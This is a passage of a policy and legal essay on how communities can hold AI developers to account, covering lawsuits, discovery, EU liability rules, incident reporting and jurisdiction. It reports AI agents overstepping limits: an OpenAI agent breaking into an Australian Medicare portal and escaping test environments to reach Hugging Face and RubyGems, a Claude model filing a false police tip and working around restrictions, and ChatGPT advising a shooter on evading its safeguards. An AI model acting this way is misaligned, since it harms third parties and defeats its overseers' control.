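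OpenAI replied that it already had parental controls, break reminders and other protections for teenagers, and that states should make policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It said nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information or similar purposes, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures do not rebut the most serious allegations, because a small group of heavy users could come to great harm without raising the average much. OpenAI's argument about policy is stronger, because a judgment binds only the companies in the case.

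### What New Mexico won from Meta

None of these AI cases has reached a verdict, so the best guide to their possible value is New Mexico's case against Meta. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued in 2023 after his investigators posed online as a 13-year-old girl and the account quickly drew sexual content and solicitations. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had hidden what it knew about the harm its apps did to children, and awarded $375 million in penalties. New Mexico allows at most $5,000 per violation, so a penalty that large requires at least 75,000 violations.

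In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair the damage to young people's mental health, including $420 million for treatment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). Meta must also improve how it detects users under 13 in the state. But the judge declined to order changes to its algorithms, partly because of the First Amendment and partly because of Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. A chatbot developer would have more trouble using Section 230, because its own model writes the answers.

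Meta said it would appeal. According to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), the two awards total $942 million, and the company made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025. The awards to New Mexico, one of the less populous American states, therefore equal less than six days of that profit.

### What a city can do

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to turn photographs of clothed women and girls into fake nude images. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Some of the operators were in Britain and Estonia, and the city could not identify others. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had shut down or become unavailable in California, and one American operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and leave the business.

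The city sued the people running the sites, not the developers of the image models the sites used. It got a quick result against defendants who might never have paid a judgment, but the result was limited. An anonymous operator can reopen under another name, and users outside California may still be able to reach a site that blocks users in the state.

Chiu could bring the case because California lets the city attorneys of its largest cities enforce the state's unfair competition law on behalf of its people, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Few American towns have this power. Federal courts generally don't let a city sue on behalf of its residents, because its authority comes from the state. A city can sue for its own losses, as New York City did in 2024 when it sought the cost of treating young people harmed by social media. The Tumbler Ridge school district is also suing on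 its own behalf.

Alder Creek's ambulance bills are this kind of loss, but some courts would still refuse to award them. After a railway tank car derailed near Flagstaff, Arizona, the city tried to recover the cost of its emergency response. A federal appeals court ruled in 1983 that taxpayers normally bear such costs, unless a statute provides otherwise. A state legislature can also end a city's case. New Orleans sued gun makers in 1998, and a law Louisiana passed the next year stopped the suit.

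### Class actions and joint suits

A class action lets one or a few people sue for everyone in the same position, but a judge must first agree that the claims have enough in common. This works best when a company has done the same thing to everybody. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle one such case with authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Few authors could have afforded to sue over one book.

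Alder Creek's patients fit a class action less easily because they asked different questions, had different illnesses and followed the advice to different degrees. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected an asbestos settlement partly because the class members' exposure and injuries varied so much. The patients would have a better chance with a claim about something uniform, such as a subscription sold with a false promise of medical accuracy.

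Even then, some members might not recover damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover damages for the false label in federal court. By the same logic, someone who read the wrong dose but never took it might get nothing for the bad advice.

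Since 2023, EU countries have had to let approved consumer groups sue for many people at once. English law is more restrictive. In *Lloyd v. Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court stopped a claim for about four million iPhone users over tracking in the Safari browser, because each would have had to prove a loss.

When injuries differ too much for a class action, victims can file separate suits and have one judge manage them together. They share the cost of experts and documents, and a few test trials show both sides what the remaining cases are worth. But each claim must still be large enough to attract a lawyer, and the 500 people who lost $400 each have claims that are too small.

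### Foreign governments in American courts

Foreign governments can sue American companies for their own losses. In *Pfizer v. India* (1978), the Supreme Court let India, Iran and the Philippines bring antitrust claims over the price of antibiotics they had bought. Australia would also be suing for its own losses if it brought a case over the OpenAI agent that breached its Medicare portal, because its government owns the portal.

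Judges are more reluctant to let a foreign government sue on behalf of its people. In 2000 a federal appeals court refused to let Mexico sue on behalf of Mexican workers at an egg farm in Maine, holding that a foreign nation needs permission from Congress or the president to bring such a suit. The next year another appeals court rejected claims by Guatemala, Nicaragua and Ukraine for the cost of treating smokers because those losses were too indirect. British Columbia's suit against OpenAI may face the same objection if the province seeks the cost of caring for survivors.

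### Elections, state budgets and settlements

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and critics say this leads to suits that win votes. Eight states sued OpenAI 20 days before the November 2026 elections, and six of them were electing an attorney general. The attorneys general were all Republicans except Arizona's, as Platformer reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

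However, the state must prove the same things whatever an official's motives, and a distant company with no local voters is not an easy target if it can afford the best lawyers. Elections also give residents some influence over a prosecutor who ignores them. The more serious problem is that some cases may get no attention. Attorneys general of both parties have taken up children's safety, but they might all ignore harm to forty heart patients in a small town.

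Another complaint is that the money goes to the state instead of the victims. On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states and several other jurisdictions over harm to children, and reached a separate deal with Texas. Most of the $17.1 billion will go to states' consumer protection funds, according to MLex's *Meta settlement to fund states' consumer protection efforts*. The way states used tobacco companies' payments after 1998 is discouraging. A federal audit found that from 2000 to 2005 states put about 30% of the money towards health care and under 5% towards reducing smoking.

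Ortutay, Chan and Huamani reported in *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* that the deal does not end suits by individuals and school districts. A penalty can also deter a company no matter who receives the money, and sending small cheques to millions of people may cost more than it is worth. New Mexico's judge avoided much of the problem by reserving most of the second award for treatment. Other states could ask for the same.

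The hardest objection concerns rules that states obtain by settlement. Meta agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day, block their use between midnight and 6 a.m. and hide "like" counts. According to Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of the settlement only if Google and TikTok, which were not part of the case, adopt similar limits and also pay into the fund.

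In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, Kosseff (2026) argues that the states used the threat of financial ruin to obtain limits on speech that they could not have passed as laws. Meta had warned that it might owe up to $1.4 trillion. A federal appeals court had already blocked a California law on "like" counts. Meta could give up its own rights but, in Kosseff's view, not those of its users.

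The states can reply that they were enforcing existing laws, that a judge approved the deal and that Meta was free to finish the trial, as it had in New Mexico. But the New Mexico case also supports Kosseff's objection, because the judge there would not order changes to the algorithms. The First Amendment does not protect false claims about safety, so the objection is weaker when a state only wants a company to stop making them. An order about what a chatbot may discuss with adults would be much easier to challenge.

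States can also refuse a deal they think is too weak. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that Florida's attorney general did so, and that Torrez complained the settlement left out protections New Mexico had already won.

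## How can a community find out what the developer did?

Doctors in Alder Creek might treat a dozen overdoses before anyone connected them with a chatbot. Once patients suspected the chatbot, they could save their own conversations, and the clinic company would have its instructions to the model and perhaps a copy of the chats. The developer would hold most of the other evidence, including the results of any tests on drug doses, complaints from other towns and the messages in which staff decided the model was ready for release. Patients need these records to prove the developer was careless, and an attorney general needs them to prove it knew its safety claims were false.

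Asking the chatbot the same question again is a poor substitute for the logs, because the answer may vary each time and the developer may have replaced the model since. Some developers delete business customers' chats within weeks, so the winter's logs could be gone by spring. Tran argues that this lack of evidence consistently puts injured people at a disadvantage and weakens the pressure on developers to prevent harm.

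### Incidents that only the developer knew about

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

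OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not notice it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

In the email, OpenAI said the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and had read program files and settings and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information. Services Australia confirmed the security flaw itself within five days, but only OpenAI had the full record of the agent's instructions and behaviour.

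Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. He also complained to Altman and described the incident in a speech at the United Nations. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and accepted that it should have responded better. It named four agencies whose sites its models had accessed, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026), and promised money for the country's cyber defences.

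Australians learned the detailed timeline because a senator asked for the government's correspondence, and a minister released almost 100 pages of it in November. A parliament can get its own government's papers this way, including what a company sent to officials, but it can't get the company's internal messages as easily.

The second incident began on 18 July, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. Claude filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

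The police then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to The Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They had held it since July without knowing that an AI system had written it. In a statement, they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

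Anthropic described most such cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task, and said it was changing its training to make this less likely. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects. It notified every government agency involved but did not name the organizations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is sensible while a website still has a flaw, but it also means that residents of other places cannot tell from the report whether their own town's website was involved.

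### What discovery can uncover

American lawsuits have a stage before trial called discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and make its employees available for questioning under oath. In federal court, the requests must be proportionate to what is at stake. If a company refuses to comply, the judge can fine it or treat a disputed fact as proven. Claimants can also demand records from outsiders, so Alder Creek's patients could get the clinic company's logs even if they sued only the developer.

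The requests can be very large. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in the copyright cases brought by the *New York Times* and others.

The patients would have to file a convincing complaint before they could get discovery. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), federal judges have dismissed complaints without enough facts to make the claim plausible, and they often pause discovery while they decide whether to dismiss. The Tumbler Ridge victims could draw on press reports that OpenAI's staff had debated whether to call the police, but forty patients in a small town might have no such leak to rely on.

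A developer can also withhold its lawyers' advice. If its lawyers ran the investigation of an accident, it may be able to keep their findings secret too, though not the underlying facts. Judges routinely let companies mark documents as confidential, so if the case settles, the next town may have to gather the evidence again. Patients can help protect the evidence by having a lawyer write to the developer soon after the first illnesses. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant records, and the letter makes it hard for the developer to claim it didn't expect one.

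Foreign developers have fewer reasons to cooperate. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that American judges can order a foreign company that is party to a lawsuit to produce documents held abroad, without first using the treaty procedure for collecting evidence. But China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without government approval. A Chinese developer might accept an American judge's penalty rather than break that law, especially if it has little property in the United States.

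### The Tumbler Ridge chat logs

British Columbia seems to have obtained more by suing OpenAI than by asking it. In September 2026, Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's ChatGPT history with the province, as Weichel reported. The province's independent privacy commissioner had also asked for information and then ordered the company to produce documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that the company challenged that order in a British Columbia court. But by early December, the province had attached the complete chat logs to its complaint in California.

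The remaining dispute in that case was over whether the public could read the shooter's ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had given three reasons to keep them sealed, but Judge Corley ruled on 3 December that OpenAI and Altman had not shown specific, compelling reasons to do so, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

Its first reason was the ongoing investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The judge replied that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it.

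OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that restricts when email and similar services may disclose their users' messages. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, or that OpenAI could not itself consent to disclosure. This part of the ruling could matter most to other victims, because courts have generally read the Act as preventing people from using a civil lawsuit to get the contents of messages from an email provider. If the Act covered chatbots, a bystander such as the cyclist in Alder Creek might be unable to get another user's conversations from the developer. But the judge decided only that OpenAI had not made its case, so another developer could still raise the Act with better arguments.

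The third reason was British Columbia's privacy law. The judge called OpenAI's reference to it "vague" and noted that, in more than a month, no person or public body in the province had claimed a privacy interest. She added that sealing everything made little sense when the press had already published many of the conversations. The magazine *Mother Jones* had reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards.

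She allowed the redaction of specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and of references to third parties, whom the victims described as living people. She refused the victims' request to also remove potentially sexual material involving a minor, because one of the main issues is how ChatGPT responded to someone who had said she was a minor with mental health problems. The amended complaints and most of the victims' briefs were due to become public on 8 December. The complete logs were to stay sealed while the two sides negotiated over what else to remove.

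OpenAI's wish to protect conversations is reasonable in general, since people tell chatbots things they would not tell their families. A living user who had harmed nobody would have a far stronger objection than OpenAI had here. But the ruling is useful to other communities because their lawyers can read how the chatbot behaved without first filing their own suit.

### American evidence for a case abroad

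A community that sues in its own country can sometimes get evidence through American courts. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, a US district court can order a person or company in its district to provide testimony or documents for use in a foreign court.

In the leading case, *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the chipmaker AMD had complained to the European Commission that its rival Intel was breaking competition law, and asked a California court for Intel's documents. The Supreme Court held that the statute could apply although the Commission was still investigating, because a foreign case need only be "within reasonable contemplation". It also held that the applicant does not have to show that it could get the same documents under the foreign country's rules.

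But the judge can refuse the request. The Supreme Court listed four factors to consider: whether the foreign court could order the disclosure itself, whether it would welcome American help, whether the applicant is trying to get around foreign limits on gathering evidence, and whether the request is too burdensome. After AMD won in the Supreme Court, the California court weighed these factors and denied its entire request.

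Suppose a patient in Montreal is suing a local clinic over a chatbot built on an American model. The developer is not part of the case, and a Quebec judge may have little power over it, so the patient would have a good chance of getting the model's test results by asking a federal court in San Francisco. The request would be weaker if the patient were also suing the developer, because the American judge could say that the Quebec court should decide what its own defendant must disclose. The statute does not apply to a developer that cannot be found in the United States.

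Section 1782 gives OpenAI another argument for moving the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia, since the victims could still ask for documents and recorded testimony from California. But the employees probably wouldn't appear in person at a Canadian trial.

### Presumptions of defect in the European Union

Most EU countries have nothing as broad as American discovery. The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with this by changing what claimants must prove. It expressly covers software and AI systems and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member country has to write it into national law.

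Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. It can also require a company to present its evidence in an understandable form, which would help patients who might otherwise receive huge volumes of test logs.

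Claimants must still, in principle, prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But Article 10 requires courts to presume that a product was defective if any of the following is true:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Once a claimant establishes a defect, courts must presume that it caused any damage typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

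If Alder Creek were in Austria, the patients could show the judge their chats and medical records and ask for the developer's dosing tests. If the developer refused, the judge would presume that the chatbot was defective. Advice to take too much of a drug typically leads to an overdose, so the judge would probably also presume that the defect caused the harm, unless the developer showed, for instance, that a patient had misread the dose. These presumptions are particularly useful against a distant company because the court does not have to seize files abroad.

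Only individuals can use these rules, and only for death, injury, damage to property or lost data. A town could not use them to recover ambulance costs, and a government could not use them if an AI agent breached its portal. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on carelessness, but, as Tran notes, the EU never adopted it.

### Who must report an incident

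None of these tools helps people who don't know they have a claim. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police learned of their incidents because the companies told them, and the new laws on reporting AI incidents probably didn't require either company to do so. On 16 September, OpenAI set up a voluntary disclosure scheme and published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

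| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Is the harmed place told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Only if it is California |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Only if it is New York |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Possibly, if it is in the EU |
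| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The authority of the country where the incident occurred | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death | Yes, if it is in the EU |

If a critical safety incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California also requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police where the danger is.

But California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers injuries from the theft of a model's weights or from the developer losing control of the model. It also covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Harm to forty people who followed a chatbot's wrong advice would not qualify, even though two of them died. Neither would the Medicare breach, as OpenAI described it, or the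 false tip in Philadelphia.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to what Alder Creek needs, because they require a report after a single death, and the report goes to the country where the death happened. They cover certain listed uses and regulated products, such as some medical devices, but may not cover a general chatbot that answers a medical question. The EU has agreed to postpone most of these rules until December 2027 or later.

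Shorter reporting deadlines would have only partly helped Australia. If California's 15-day deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due by 15 August. But these deadlines start only when the company discovers or identifies an incident, and OpenAI had taken up to 54 days to do that.

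The reports are also mostly secret. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymized annual summaries. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more frankly, and it protects systems that still have flaws, but it keeps harmed towns from reading and using the reports.

When personal data leaks, by contrast, every US state requires companies to tell the people affected, and the GDPR requires the same if the risk to them is high. Under a similar duty to tell the owner of a hacked server, or a clinic whose chatbot gives dangerous advice, the right people would have learned of the Medicare breach sooner. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and could include such a duty, but it would have to make the law bind a company in San Francisco.

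## Can one place's law bind a developer based in another?

Legislators usually bind a company abroad by linking a law to something within their own jurisdiction, such as a sale, a user or the use of a product. A regulator cannot fine a developer under that law if the developer has no such link. The European Union's laws include some of the broadest links, and its regulators have already used them against AI developers.

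### The GDPR's three tests

Article 3 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, has three main tests, and a company that meets any one of them must comply.

The establishment test covers companies with some stable arrangement for doing business in the EU. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019), which the national privacy regulators agreed, allow a single employee or agent to be enough for an online company, wherever its computers are. In one of the board's examples, a Chinese shopping website handles all its data in China but runs its European marketing from an office in Berlin. The GDPR covers its European sales because the office helps to make them profitable. In another, a South African hotel chain has a website in German and French but no office or other stable arrangement in the EU, so it has no establishment there.

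The hotel chain might still meet the offering test, which covers companies with no presence in the EU that offer goods or services to people there, even for free. The company must intentionally target those people, according to HSF Kramer's *EDPB adopts final guidelines on GDPR extra-territoriality* (2019). A developer that sells chatbot subscriptions in euros to Austrians is covered, but an American news app meant only for the US market is not, even if an American tourist opens it in Rome. The person must be in the EU, but Privacy World's *Article 3(2) of the GDPR and the second criterion* notes that citizenship and residence make no difference.

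The monitoring test covers companies that track the behaviour of people in the EU, for example by following their web browsing to choose advertisements. It applies only to behaviour within the EU, so tracking Austrians on holiday in New York would not count. European regulators relied on this test when they fined Clearview AI. It is less clear whether copying Europeans' public posts to train a model counts as monitoring, because the European Data Protection Board does not treat every online collection of personal data as monitoring.

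The GDPR covers particular uses of data, not companies as a whole. A developer may have to follow it for Austrian subscribers' chats but not for Texans'. If Alder Creek were in Austria, the law would cover the developer's own app there. It probably would not bind a developer that had only published its model's weights for patients' chats with the clinic's chatbot, because that developer would never receive the chats.

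### The AI Act's market and output tests

Under Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, a company based anywhere must comply if it places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. Placing a product on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT, but a developer that sells a chatbot only to hospitals in Brazil has not.

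The Act also covers foreign companies if people use the output of their AI systems in the EU. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, give the example of an African firm that produces a credit score that a European lender relies on. The Act may cover that firm even though it has sold no software in Europe. It would not cover a fraud detection tool that an African bank uses only for its business at home.

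What counts as "used" in the EU is unsettled. Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies wherever an AI system's output "is used in the Union", but the Act's preamble refers to output that is "intended to be used" there. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi uses AI to write a medical summary for a patient, who later shows it to a doctor in Vienna. The hospital might have to comply with EU law under Article 2's wording, but would not under the preamble's.

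The preamble also lists direct download as one way to place a general-purpose model on the market. In Alder Creek, the patients might not be able to sue the developer that only published its weights. If the town were in Austria, the AI Act would therefore still apply to that developer. Its duties would be lighter if it used an open-source licence and its model was not among the most powerful.

Even if the Act bound the developer, it would not require the developer to prevent wrong doses. Most developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Only those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The strict duties on accuracy and testing apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU has delayed them until August 2028 for some of these systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).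 The Act also gives injured people no right to damages.

### Ways around the AI Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion, in which a company obeys the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. It groups the possible methods by whether a company tries to stay outside the EU AI Act's scope, qualify for an exemption or move into a category with fewer duties.

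To stay outside the scope, a foreign company could have staff abroad read the AI's output, make a decision themselves and send only that decision to Europe. The company could then argue that Europeans were relying on a person, not an AI system. In an Austrian version of Alder Creek, a nurse in another country might read the chatbot's answer and phone the patient, who would still get the wrong dose. A company could also pass the AI's output through a simple program that follows fixed rules, or train its models outside the EU, where it is uncertain whether EU copyright law applies.

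A company could also misuse the Act's exemptions. The Act does not cover AI built solely for scientific research, so a company could label commercial work as research and later use the results in its products. It could also call a model open source while withholding documentation or attaching a restrictive licence. A company selling an AI system for schools, which can be a high-risk use, could present it as a general-purpose model that happens to suit schools, to get into a category with lighter rules.

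These are mostly predictions. The Act was new when the paper appeared, so the paper had little evidence of companies doing any of this and relied on older examples, such as Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. The Act's drafters foresaw part of the problem, since the preamble explains that the output test is meant to prevent circumvention. A court might therefore treat the arrangement with the nurse on the phone as circumvention. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. That is little for the largest developers, so small companies may be more tempted to avoid the Act.

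### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy was the first EU country to fine a developer under the GDPR over a generative AI service, but the fine no longer stands. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop handling Italian users' data (Chiara, 2025). It lifted the order on condition that OpenAI took steps such as publishing a privacy policy.

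In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and told it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The regulator said that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little about the training and had no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI had also failed to report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante.

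By then OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, which Ireland's privacy regulator had recognized in February 2024 as the company's base in the EU. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on data handling that affects several countries. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before February. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, disagreed and annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. It held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland because it had not made its final decision when OpenAI's Irish base was recognized.

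The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. It also did not address OpenAI's argument that the Garante had not properly explained why the offering test covered ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022. So the ruling does not show that EU law failed to bind a company in San Francisco. But it lets a company change its regulator during an investigation by opening an office in another EU country.

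The one-stop shop has a good purpose, which is to spare companies from separate proceedings in every EU country over the same conduct. The Garante would also have had a say in an Irish decision. In practice, though, the launch of ChatGPT has gone unpunished. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European regulator had issued a final decision about it when the court ruled.

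The same article argues that the temporary ban achieved more than the fine. Within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. Ireland's regulator also got results without a fine in 2024. It went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and the company agreed to stop. A developer can contest a fine for years, but if it wants to keep its European users, it has reason to respond quickly when its service there is threatened.

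### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still being tested?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or recall it in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers.

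OpenAI and Anthropic soon became the first test of these powers. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Constantin (2026) reported in October that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that it found them insufficient and sent formal requests (*'AI must remain under human direction'*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

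Some lawyers think the Act does not cover these incidents. Article 2 excludes any research, testing or development of an AI model before a company places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Hugging Face case fits this argument. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI said in its technical report that a research model for internal use had the "broadest confirmed role".

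The Commission told Soares that the duties of companies with advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. On that view, the escapes could show that the companies had failed to assess and reduce the risks of their models. This argument is persuasive for a model that a company later releases in the EU, but harder to apply to one it never releases, because the Act may not cover that model at all. Andrš argues that the Act may still cover models that companies use only internally.

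Article 2 also says that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes and breaks into a real company's servers hardly meets that definition, though it seems to fit the phrase itself. Anthropic's exercise with randomly chosen live web pages, which produced the false tip to the Philadelphia police, comes closer to meeting it.

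The Commission has already treated the Act as covering some accidents during testing. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice and promised in it to reassess risks after serious incidents. The Commission could ask whether they have kept that promise for models already on sale in Europe, without first settling how far the exemption goes.

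If the lawyers are right about the exemption, a developer with no products in the EU could test an agent that broke into a hospital's computers in Vienna, and the AI Office would have no case under the Act. Austrian criminal law might still apply, and so might the GDPR if the developer met one of its conditions for coverage.

### How far can a US state's AI law reach?

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law will bind companies whose engineers work mostly in California. Even if the federal government does not override such laws, a developer can argue that they interfere with trade between states, do not cover conduct outside the state, or violate the right to free speech.

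The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that trade even where Congress has passed no law, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down state laws that favour local companies over outsiders. They can also strike down a law that treats both alike if its burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, under a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

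Companies used to argue that a state could never control business beyond its borders, citing cases such as *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that tied beer prices there to prices in neighbouring states.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) rejected most of that argument. California's voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Almost all of California's pork comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to change their barns or give up a large market. All nine justices rejected a general ban on state laws that control business elsewhere. By five votes to four, the Court also dismissed the producers' claim that California had burdened trade too heavily, although a majority would keep the *Pike* test.

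A state still cannot directly regulate deals that take place entirely elsewhere and have no connection to it. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a Minnesota law against steep price rises for generic drugs, because the law applied to sales between companies outside the state.

A law that requires safety tests for every AI model offered in the state looks much like California's pork law. A developer could object that it trains one model for the whole country, so one state's training rules would apply everywhere. The pork producers made a similar complaint about their farms and lost. A state would have a much weaker case if it tried to regulate a model that nobody offered or used there. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 avoided this problem by covering only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

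Many state courts, like federal ones, presume that a statute does not apply outside the jurisdiction that enacted it unless it clearly says otherwise. In Illinois, the relevant events must have happened "primarily and substantially" in the state, under *Avery v. State Farm* (2005). Google relied on this presumption when people sued it under Illinois's law on biometric data, such as face scans, arguing that its conduct had taken place on remote servers. As Yew and colleagues recount, the judge refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

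Alder Creek's patients could point out that they typed their questions and read the answers at home. They would have more trouble if the statute regulated how developers train a model, since the training happened elsewhere. But the presumption against applying a law outside its territory only helps judges interpret the law, so a legislature can overcome it by stating that the law covers any developer that offers a model to the state's residents.

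### When a state law affects speech

The First Amendment limits what a state may demand of any developer, including one based in that state. California requires companies that offer generative AI to its residents to publish a summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that California was forcing it to speak and was taking its trade secrets without compensation by making it reveal them to rivals. In March 2026 a federal judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win and refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling did not settle whether the law is valid.

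Courts are more willing to let a state make a company disclose plain facts about its product than its opinions on disputed subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably gone too far by making social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Limits on what AI may produce are the hardest to defend. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material.

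Alder Creek's state would therefore be fairly safe in requiring developers to test a chatbot's medical answers and publish the results. It would take a bigger risk by barring chatbots from discussing doses at all.

### Laws made by other people's voters

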